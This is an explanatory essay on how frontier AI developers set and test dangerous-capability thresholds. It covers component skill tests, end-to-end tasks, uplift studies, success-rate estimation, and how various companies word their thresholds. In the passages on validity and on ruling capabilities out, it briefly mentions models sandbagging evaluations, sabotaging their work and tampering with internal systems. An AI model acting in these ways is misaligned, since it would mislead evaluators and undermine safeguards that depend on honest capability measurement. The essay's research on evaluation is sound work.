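# Outcome Metrics and Component Skills in Dangerous-Capability Thresholds for AI

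## Capability thresholds and four kinds of evidence for them

A frontier safety policy is an AI developer's published plan for tying safeguards to the capabilities of its most advanced models. METR, a research group that evaluates such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first policy that September. Sixteen companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve developers had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

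Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or reconsider whether to continue. The most common thresholds cover helping someone build a biological weapon, mounting cyberattacks, and automating AI research. California now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, so the practice is no longer entirely voluntary. Finding good evidence that a particular model has reached a threshold is still difficult. The possible evidence ranges from exam scores to the amount of money stolen.

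### If-then commitments

Most of these policies make conditional commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025, explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and, if necessary, will delay release or further training until it does. Part of the appeal is political. People who expect a dangerous model next year and people who never expect one can accept the same commitment, since the sceptics think it will require little beyond running tests.

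Such a commitment needs a threshold, a test for it and a safeguard that must follow, and OpenAI had to use all three in the summer of 2026. Its framework has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only the goal. On August 7, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after early evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that an upcoming model called Astra was at the Critical level.

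OpenAI introduced safeguards at that point, before anyone had shown that Astra met the Critical threshold. It tightened network and tool access, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security rules. Eleven days later, much of that work was still on hold, as was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed the wider slowdown partly to a separate security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 1, after more testing, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

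Evidence may be too weak both to rule out a capability (show that a model lacks it) and to rule it in (show that the model has it). OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets the threshold" in twenty-five days. Anthropic's uncertainty about biological weapons has lasted far longer. It introduced stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky (2026) reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial.

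People also disagree about how firmly the "then" should bind a company. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready, and it now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Karnofsky, who led the revision, argues that rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to the wrong action. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), treats the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments. The revised policy still contains thresholds, so Anthropic still has to judge when a model reaches them.

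### Choosing what to put a threshold on

Not every harmful ability deserves this machinery. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky calls the capability in an if-then commitment a tripwire and proposes five criteria for a good one:

- A plausible threat model connects the capability to harm. That is, a widely available model with the ability would, without special safeguards, add to the risks that society already faces.
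- The safeguards are hard to build. If they were cheap and quick, the developer could simply adopt them at the first sign of trouble.
- The potential damage is very large. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is concrete enough to guide the design of a limit eval, his name for the hardest practicable test of the capability.
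- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

The damage criterion rules out many candidates. A model very useful for fraud would do harm, but Karnofsky expects early cases to push banks to improve detection, perhaps using the same AI, before losses grew large enough to meet the criterion. Biological weapons easily meet it, since COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars. He is less sure about software vulnerabilities. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage, so many more attacks of that size could qualify, but only if defenders failed to keep up.

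Probabilities and dollar figures measure risk, and a capability is only one of the factors that determine risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries use such thresholds. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the simplest version, a developer multiplies likelihood by severity and compares the result with a limit it fixed beforehand. If releasing a model adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that would cost $1 trillion, the expected cost is 0.0001 × $1 trillion, or $100 million a year.

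Risk can change while capability stays the same, because it also depends on who has access to the model, how many of them mean harm and how well society has prepared. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" for a class of hazards that includes models tampering with an organisation's systems. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, which a skill score would not have reflected.

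Koessler and her co-authors see advantages in risk thresholds. Measuring risks in a common unit would let a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, and setting a limit in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk turned up is acceptable. But nobody can yet estimate the risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, knowledge is split between companies that understand the models and governments that understand the attackers, and a company that must keep its risk estimate under a limit has a reason to produce a low one. There is also little agreement on where to set the limit. Across industries and countries, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Koessler and her co-authors therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds,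 by tracing the paths from an ability to a harm, and then to rely chiefly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. That seems right for now, though it makes those decisions depend mostly on being able to tell what a model can do.

### Four kinds of evidence

There are four kinds of evidence for a dangerous capability, and they differ in how directly they relate to the harm. As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could run a small online shop that sells second-hand bicycles.

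The developer could begin with component skill tests, each covering one ability the job would need. For example, the model might reconcile invoices, answer an angry customer, and work out a price from a spreadsheet of past sales. Each item has a marking scheme. The developer can run the whole set in an afternoon and repeat it on the next version of the model.

In an end-to-end task, the model has to do the entire job. For example, it might get a simulated shop and $5,000, with an instruction to increase that sum over three months of simulated trading, and the evaluators look at the final balance. A model that scores very well on invoice tasks can still go bankrupt if, in week nine, it fails to account for an agreement it made with a supplier in week two.

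An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance at a task. Researchers might recruit 200 people who have never run a shop, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare the two groups' profits after six months. If the novices without the model do nearly as well, the model adds little, however well it scored on its own.

Another kind of evidence is real-world outcomes, such as how many shops the model runs, how much they earn, and how many fail. These outcomes involve real customers and conditions that no examiner chose. But they can be measured only after the change has happened, and they also depend on factors other than the model's ability, such as its price, the law, and whether owners are willing to let it run their shops.

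"Outcome metric" is the general term for end-to-end tasks, uplift studies and real-world outcomes, which all measure results but otherwise have little in common. A simulated shop can run overnight on a server, while the trial with 200 novices would take most of a year and a good deal of money, so a call to "measure outcomes" means little unless it specifies which kind. Their order by distance from the harm is also only approximate, because it depends on which harm is feared. An uplift study comes close to the harm when the fear is of a person with a capable assistant. If the fear is of a model that acts alone, the end-to-end task is the more direct measure, and a trial with human helpers could fail to test the relevant ability.

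### The threshold and the test

A threshold is the wording in a policy, and a test is how anyone checks whether a model has reached it. The two may not match. For example, a developer might set its threshold at "able to run a small business at a profit", which describes an outcome, but test only whether the model can handle the invoices. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes "outcome-based" thresholds, which start from a catastrophe to prevent and the scenarios that could lead to it, but even these leave the choice of test open.

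Karnofsky found a mismatch between thresholds and tests in the policies that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had in force in 2024. The thresholds concerned dangerous capabilities, such as significantly helping an amateur to develop a biological threat, but the tests were much easier, such as answering questions about such weapons. He thought this was practical while models were weak. If any model with the dangerous capability could pass the easy test, then a model that truly cannot pass it lacks that capability. This inference requires a serious effort at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training, because a poor prompt can make a capable model fail. Passing the test does not show whether a model has the dangerous capability, and a model may pass only because the answers were in its training data.

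This reasoning no longer works in biology. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to argue that it was high. One response is to use a harder test. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment suggests laboratory exercises with a harmless stand-in, as a step between the quiz and an experiment in which amateurs try to make an actual weapon, which nobody could run. It also suggests trials in which a human expert plays the AI over chat, to learn which steps are hardest and where advice helps most. Another response is to set an alert threshold below the real one and act when a model reaches it.

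Anthropic has also stopped trying to specify its tests in advance. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it states that it cannot yet give highly specific detail beforehand on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This avoids committing the company to a test that the next model will easily pass, but it also gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

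### Validity, gaming and warning time

Three questions help to judge any of these measures. The first is whether the measure is valid, meaning that it captures the danger. Skill tests are most often doubted on this point, but an uplift study can also lack validity if its participants are students working for an afternoon and the main concern is a determined person with a year to spend.

The next question is how easily someone can shift the result while the danger stays the same. A developer can train on questions that resemble the test, or put little effort into elicitation. A model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The people who interpret the scores also face pressure. Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause, and Karnofsky writes of "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare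 that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, identifies the same incentive in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Finally, measures differ in how much warning they give. A leading indicator changes before the dangerous capability or its effects arrive, and a lagging indicator changes only afterwards. Safeguards take time to build, so even a valid measure may be of little use if its results come late. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

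The first argument for testing component skills is that they give earlier warning than the other kinds of evidence. A skill test costs little, needs no volunteers and harms nobody. A developer can run it on a half-trained model, repeat it every few weeks and plot the trend. The developer can also see which ability the model still lacks, whereas a failed end-to-end task may show only that something went wrong. While models still fail these tests, the results can also rule out a danger, which is most of what a developer needs from them.

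People fear outcomes, such as someone using a model to start an outbreak, rather than the model's knowledge of virology itself. Outcomes are also easier to explain to a government or a rival company. A minister can act on the finding that novices with the model succeeded and novices without it failed, whereas Anthropic concedes that its own uncertainty about thresholds has weakened its case when it asks others to act. A list of component skills is someone's guess at what the whole task requires, and it helps only to the extent that success on the parts predicts success on the whole.

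## How skill scores relate to success at a whole task

Suppose a job has n steps and a model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the job with probability p^n. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time therefore finishes a 20-step job about once in 87 attempts.

| Success at each step | Whole job, one try per step | Whole job, one retry per step |
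|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 44% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |

Because of this arithmetic, skill scores can give a warning while whole-task results are still near zero. As success at each step rises from 70% to 80%, success at the whole job rises from about 0.1% to 1%. An evaluator who ran the job 20 times at each level would probably see only failures. As success at each step then rises from 90% to 99%, success at the whole job goes from rare to routine. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) note in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that slight improvements in an error rate can in this way make an ability seem to emerge from nowhere.

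From the same formula, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the longest job that a model can complete with probability s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy per step. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. The second model can do jobs ten times as long, but the two score almost identically on a skill test because the test is saturated, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish between models.

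### Retries, weak links and shared causes

Real jobs break the formula's assumptions, often in ways that make a model more likely to succeed than p^n implies. The right-hand column of the table allows one retry per step. A model that succeeds at a step 80% of the time fails twice in a row only 4% of the time, so its success rate rises to 96% per step and 44% for the whole job. This assumes that the model detects its failure, that the failure does no lasting damage, and that the second try is independent of the first.

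The last assumption, that attempts are independent, is doubtful. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites figures from Nguyen and Fithian, who looked at repeated runs of the same models on METR's tasks. The runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. A model that has just failed is probably facing something it cannot do, so a retry will help less than the table suggests.

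An average skill score can hide a step that the model usually fails. A model that succeeds 99% of the time at 19 steps of a task and 5% of the time at the remaining one has an average of 94%. If it succeeded at that average rate on all 20 steps, it would have about a 31% chance of finishing the task, but its actual chance is 4%. If a human collaborator does the hard step, the chance rises to 83%. The model could therefore be nearly harmless alone but very useful to someone who has the one skill it lacks.

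How often a model completes a task also depends on whether its failures at different steps fall on the same runs. Suppose a task has 20 necessary steps and a model scores 80% on each. If every step depends on understanding one piece of software, the model may finish almost 80% of the time, since the runs in which it understands the software go well throughout. If its failures fall on different runs, it may never finish. Whatever the correlation, the model cannot complete the task more often than it completes the weakest step, and it must complete the task at least as often as 100% minus the sum of the steps' failure rates. That allows any success rate from 0% to 80% for 20 steps at 80%, but only 80% to 99% for 20 steps at 99%. Component scores are therefore very informative when one is very low or all are very high, and much less so in between. Even then, the list of steps has to be complete,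 and each step has to be as easy in the task as it was in the test.

A step may well be harder within a whole task than when tested alone. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, told them which word to look up at each turn, and asked for a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Even so, the success rate of Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have completed 15 turns 86% of the time. The researchers then planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns and found that the more they planted, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Larger models were no less prone to this effect. Models that reason before answering did not show it, and one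 of them, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Researchers have not settled whether long real tasks behave like this. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's results fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so a model with a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task would have a 25% chance on a two-hour one. In 2026 Ord instead concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on.

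Zhao shows that the curves behind that conclusion cannot support it. If some tasks are harder than others, the failure rate can be constant within each task but still appear to decline when the tasks are pooled. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs suggested a rising failure rate for five frontier models in one release of METR's data. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and both results rest on assumptions that the data cannot test. For now, nobody can safely extrapolate from a model's success on short tasks to its success on much longer ones.

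### Estimating success rates close to zero

Running the whole task avoids these problems, but rare successes are hard to detect. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,000 attempts to see a success. Few developers will pay for that many when each attempt takes hours. A low success rate still matters because someone who wants the result can run the model many times.

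In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate success rates that are too low to measure directly. Højmark and colleagues describe and test both. The milestone method splits the task into stages that the model must pass in order. Evaluators start the model at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, measure how often it passes, and multiply the rates together. Suppose a task has three stages and the model passes each stage 10% of the time. A hundred attempts at the whole task would most likely produce no successes, but a hundred attempts at each stage would produce about ten successes per stage, enough for a usable estimate of one in 1,000 for the whole task.

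When a model cannot pass any stage, the evaluators use the expert best-of-N method. Each time the model has to act, they draw N possible actions from it and rank them by the probability the model gave them. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the model has received. If the expert picks option number i, the evaluators count log2(i(i+1)) bits of help, which divides the estimated success rate by i(i+1). Picking the third option, for example, divides the estimate by 12.

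Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo could sometimes complete, so they could compare the estimates with the true success rate. They ran each full task 100 times and each milestone 100 times. When they counted only runs that passed every milestone in order, the milestone estimates were good for nine of the ten tasks. But an attacker cares about the final result, however the model reaches it. When the researchers counted every run with a correct final answer, the estimates were consistently too low, and the true rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% confidence interval on seven tasks. The models had found routes that the milestones did not cover, even though the researchers had chosen highly sequential tasks, which should have suited the method.

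The expert method did worse, with estimates that were too low on every task and bore little relation to the true rates. The main cause is the formula, which halves the estimate at each step even when the correct option is ranked first. A model whose first choice was right at all ten steps of a task would receive an estimate of one in 1,024, although it needed no help.

Ten tasks and two old models are a small sample, but the reasons for the bias have little to do with the models tested. The bias is also a safety problem, because a developer who relied on these estimates would think a model less capable than it is.

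Even an accurate estimate of a model's chance of success on one attempt can understate its total chance if it can retry. In one of DeepMind's tests, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones, and DeepMind put the chance that a complete attempt would succeed below one in 2,700. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tries at individual milestones a model with such a record could make while its total chance of success stays under 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit is 169 tries if every failure sends the model back to the start, but only 10 if the model keeps its progress.

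The gap is so large because a model that loses its progress when it fails needs four successes in a row, and its chance of getting them grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. With saved progress, the chance grows roughly with the fourth power of that number, so doubling the attempts multiplies the risk by about 16. Both figures also assume that the failures have no common cause. If the models failed only because they lacked a certain tool or prompt, someone who supplied it might succeed at once, and the 40 failures would be very weak evidence about that possibility.

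### Forecasting whole tasks from cheap benchmarks

A forecaster can look at how skill scores and whole-task results have moved together across many models, instead of multiplying skill scores together. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of doing this on 38 models. The most accurate used a model's release date to predict a single measure of general ability, extracted from scores on several benchmarks, and then used that measure to predict the model's score on the benchmark in question. Its typical error was about 8 percentage points. A version that used Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on people's votes for the better of two answers, was off by about 10 points, and the researchers used it to forecast harder tests in which models act as agents.

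The forecasts depended heavily on elicitation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the researchers' simple setup and 62% with the best public one. The researchers forecast that the leading models would score 54% in January 2026 with the simple setup and 87% with the best one. Dates were harder to forecast than scores. For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the central forecast was that models would match the expert baseline around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be of much use to a developer planning safeguards.

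Later work has made score predictions more accurate and far cheaper. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) took 19 benchmarks that test single abilities, such as reasoning or following instructions, and selected the questions that best tracked scores on four agent benchmarks. They fitted a formula to 13 of 14 models and used it to predict the scores of the one left out. Their predictions missed by less than 4 percentage points on average and ranked pairs of models correctly about 85% of the time, at under 1% of the cost of running the agent tests.

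Off-the-shelf scores are much worse predictors of success at a whole task. *APTBench* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B-A22B scored highest of the models compared on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but did worse than many lower-scoring models on Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks. Most models scored between 80 and 90 on the general tests, while their Terminal-Bench scores ranged from 15 to over 40. This is roughly what p^n predicts, since small differences near the top of a skill test can become large ones over a long task.

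Results on one agent benchmark also don't necessarily predict results on another. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) finds that model rankings on TAU2 Telecom, a popular test of tool use, did not predict rankings on routine office work, such as extracting data from files and databases. Llama 4 Maverick was usable for some of the office work but scored 18% on TAU2 Telecom, about half the score of a much smaller model.

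These findings are compatible because Song and colleagues chose questions that tracked a particular target, whereas a headline score on a general benchmark isn't fitted to one. But their method requires models that have already attempted the target task with varying success. If every model so far has scored zero on a dangerous task, the formula can't be fitted. The method is also least tested on new models that are better than all those used to build the formula, which is the case that matters most for a safety policy.

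Some developers use general benchmarks only as an early warning. Microsoft's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), accepts a benchmark as a leading indicator only if the best models typically score below 70%, it measures an advanced general ability such as mathematical reasoning, and it has enough questions to average out random variation. The 70% rule leaves room for scores to rise, but a model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time could still be far from completing a 20-step job.

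### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

A skill test can rule out a danger without anyone having to predict the model's success rate on the whole task. That rate cannot be higher than the model's success rate on any necessary step, so one very low score is enough. High scores on every skill tested do not prove that the model can complete the task, because the tests may have left out a necessary step.

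Karnofsky's limit evals, the hardest practicable tests, can guide the design of easier ones. In one example, the model guides an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Once a team has described a limit eval, it can build easier tests, provided it can show that any model able to pass the limit eval would also pass them. As with the easy tests in the 2024 policies, failing is evidence that the model lacks the capability, while passing only means that the team needs a harder test.

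Karnofsky accepts that a model could pass a limit eval, the hardest practical test, and still lack the dangerous capability, because helping someone under controlled conditions differs from helping a real attacker. But he argues that, with no practical way left to check, the developer should assume a strong possibility that the capability is there and act accordingly, without waiting for proof. Anthropic places its models' biological abilities in a "zone of ambiguity" short of that point, where easy tests no longer provide reassurance.

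A low skill score may not rule out success at the whole task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes "bottleneck assessments", which test for an ability that experts think an attacker would otherwise lack. If a novice with the model still performs well below expert level on a key technical task, the developer may conclude that the bottleneck remains. But the experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck. For example, a model that is poor at devising new biological threats could still help to make a known one. A model that fails the assessment might pass with internet access or with tools released later. An attacker could also combine two models that each failed alone, one with good ideas and the other better at carrying them out.

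When no bottleneck is left, the Forum suggests simulating a large part of the threat from end to end, for instance in an uplift study. Such a simulation doesn't depend on guessing which skill is essential, but a negative result may only mean that the study was too small.

A developer's argument for ruling out a capability may also weaken before the developer has a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Because the company acted as though the threshold might be close, it did not have to settle whether the model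 had crossed it.

### Buying time before the threshold

An alert threshold builds the same caution into a policy. Suppose the real threshold for the 20-step job is a 50% success rate, which requires 96.6% success at each step. A developer could set its alert at 10% success on the whole job, which corresponds to 89.1% per step. If success at each step rises by 2.5 percentage points a month, the alert gives three months' notice. An alert set at 80% per step would give more than six months' notice, though the whole job would then succeed only 1% of the time. The earlier alert is more likely to be false, because progress may stall or a single hard step may keep blocking the job.

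The safety buffer is the distance between the alert and the real threshold. It has to cover the time it takes to build safeguards, the time until the next round of tests, and any improvement in elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum points out that users may find better prompts and tools within months of a model's launch, and so draw out abilities that nobody could at launch. It suggests leaving room for this or giving test results an expiry date.

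Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer, meaning that its tests should give warning while a dangerous model was still a sixfold increase in training scale away. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin. It could not confidently make such predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but conceded that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The same update lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, so a buffer has to cover more time.

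To verify the buffer, Anthropic would have had to predict, before training, how a model six times larger in scale would perform. The table shows that if the extra scale raised success at each step from 90% to 95%, success at the whole job would rise from 12% to 36%. If success at each step rose to 99% instead, success at the whole job would be 82%. An error of 4 points in forecasting success at each step could therefore determine whether the buffer held.

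Another way to gain time is to set several warning points before a model reaches a dangerous capability. In *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, proposes that developers identify the smaller abilities a model would need before it could do something catastrophic. Apollo calls these "but for" skills, since the dangerous act would be impossible without them. It arranges them in zones that run from basic abilities to a red line, and wants developers to report each skill to government AI safety institutes as soon as they find it, before they release the model. The institutes could then warn one another, and companies could attach safeguards to each zone instead of waiting for one large threshold.

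That would give outsiders more to check than a single broad threshold does. But the zones depend on the chosen skills being necessary and on models acquiring them in roughly the expected order. In Højmark's experiments, some models found their own way past the milestones, which gives reason to doubt both assumptions. Developers would also need a forecast with each alert, because reaching one zone doesn't show how soon a model will reach the next.

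## How companies and laws have worded their thresholds

The simplest way to word a threshold is to name a benchmark and a score. Magic, a start-up that builds models for programming, did this in its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy. It promised full testing for dangerous capabilities once its models passed a certain score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. According to METR, the policy covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, autonomous replication and, potentially, biological weapons. Magic described the dangerous level of each in words. In biology, for example, one sign was that a non-expert with the model's help could "synthesize a viable pandemic agent".

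Magic used the programming score, which is not direct evidence of that ability, only to decide when more expensive testing had to start. Magic still had to develop the dangerous-capability tests, which it promised to do before deploying a frontier coding model, so the trigger also had to come early enough to leave time for that work.

### Scores as limits

xAI, the developer of Grok, used numbers as limits that a model had to stay under before release. In a draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) gave examples of possible limits, including 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best language models already scored 35.4%. A model as knowledgeable as those could meet a 15% limit only if training or safeguards kept it from answering.

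xAI later adopted limits that were explicitly about behaviour. Under the December 2025 version, xAI (2025) would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions from an internal set on biology and chemistry. The model also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares its answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model with all the knowledge needed to make a weapon could pass the first test by reliably refusing to answer. xAI still listed the virology test and three other capability benchmarks, but set no limits for them.

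*MASK* was an odd choice for measuring the risk of loss of control. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the framework with the same limit, objects that the benchmark has "almost nothing to do with" catastrophic misalignment. Even if the benchmark were a good test, the limit would allow a model that lied 49% of the time.

The xAI framework that took effect on June 30, 2026 contains no numerical limits and names no benchmarks. xAI (2026) bases the final decision on "an overall judgment" of all the evidence. It promises to review the risk tiers for each category of risk but does not say what those tiers are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published a month earlier, makes the same promise and then gives tables of tiers. xAI had also become more worried about hacking. In December it reported that outside tests placed its models below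 a human professional in offensive cyber ability. By June it described frontier models in general as already able to give attackers meaningful help.

### What happens when a benchmark saturates

Saturation does little harm when a score only triggers further testing, as at Magic. Once every new model passes the score, every new model gets the full tests, and the company loses only a way to tell which models could have skipped them. A ceiling on capability is harder to keep. When every competitive model exceeds it, the developer has to stop releasing models, raise the ceiling, or decide that it applies only to the model with its safeguards on. Stopping releases is expensive, so the developer is likely to raise or narrow a numerical ceiling once it would block a release.

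OpenAI keeps scores out of its policy and puts them in the system card, the safety report that comes with each model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, as the "indicative threshold" on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. Astra scored 48.4%, and OpenAI is considering retiring the test because it may be close to saturation. It has already retired the two tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity.

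Some of the newer biology tests require a model to predict unpublished experimental results, and they have no obvious expert score to use as a pass mark. For three of them, OpenAI set provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledged that choosing them was difficult. The policy's wording can therefore stay the same while the tests change, but OpenAI chooses a new pass mark for each new test, and an outsider who reads only the policy cannot tell what that mark is.

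Microsoft's rule against using saturated benchmarks deals with the same problem at an earlier stage. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft uses general benchmarks to decide which models get deeper testing. The benchmarks cover six broad abilities, including scientific reasoning, spatial understanding and advanced software engineering. Microsoft runs them during and after the main training, after later refinement, before deployment, and at least every six months. It considers them the most useful leading indicator for now, but intends to move towards testing for the dangerous capabilities directly.

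This screening relies on dangerous abilities arriving together with general ones. A model trained heavily on virology might be dangerous despite ordinary scores in mathematics and programming. Microsoft screens models it has substantially fine-tuned, but it uses the same general benchmarks. It does not specify what score shows the "frontier capabilities" that lead to deeper testing.

Deeper testing ends in a rating of low, medium, high or critical, and Microsoft describes these levels in words because it wants flexibility while the science is young. Its levels for autonomy are the most concrete:

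| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Software tasks worth a few hours of human work, with human help when complex errors arise |
| High | A range of tasks worth several days of human work, recovering from complex errors, or nearly all coding tasks at expert level |
| Critical | The entire process of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly speeding it up |

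The lower levels describe tasks that an evaluator could set. The critical level adds an effect on the pace and cost of research, which is much harder to establish in a test. If a model reaches either of the top two levels, Microsoft must add safeguards that lower its rating to medium or low before deploying it. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of dangers in 2026 but has not yet set thresholds for them.

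### Whether a model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe

Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, as quoted by METR, first identified catastrophic outcomes and then the threat scenarios that could produce them. One outcome was the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario that could lead to this outcome, small groups of such people became able to carry out complex laboratory protocols consistently.

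A model reached Meta's critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta promised to stop development if it could not mitigate the risk. The high and moderate thresholds depended on how much uplift the model gave towards a scenario. The scenarios describe what people achieve, so an uplift study is more direct evidence about them than a skill score is.

The Frontier Model Forum calls these thresholds outcome-based and argues for them because the same abilities can serve good and bad ends. Knowledge of how viruses replicate helps people make both vaccines and weapons, so a threshold on that knowledge would cover both uses, while a threat scenario specifies the harmful one. Scenarios should also stay useful longer than benchmarks, because a group of amateurs producing a pathogen will still be a danger after models have saturated every current virology test.

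A separate argument supports using the word "uniquely". If an attacker can get the same help from a textbook or a free model, withholding a new model may deprive people of its benefits without protecting anyone. A threshold that ignored these alternatives could also apply to search engines.

But the alternatives include other companies' models. Suppose five companies each have a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. All five models could fall below the threshold because none is unique, even though the world would be safer if none of them existed. The rule also favours companies that build such a model later. The first company's model meets the threshold, but if the company releases it anyway, its rivals can cite that release to argue that their own models add nothing.

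A new model can add risk even when it is no more capable than those already available. Suppose each company's safeguards stop a particular attacker 90% of the time, independently of the rest. The attacker's chance of getting help is 10% with one model available and rises to 41% (1 − 0.9^5) with five. The fifth model alone adds nearly 7 percentage points. The increase would be smaller if the same trick tended to work on every model, but larger if the new model had weaker safeguards than its rivals.

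A fixed baseline prevents rivals' releases from shifting the threshold. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, used a baseline without generative AI. But these baselines become less realistic each year. A model might meet the threshold even though free models had long offered the same help, and strict safeguards on the new model would then achieve little.

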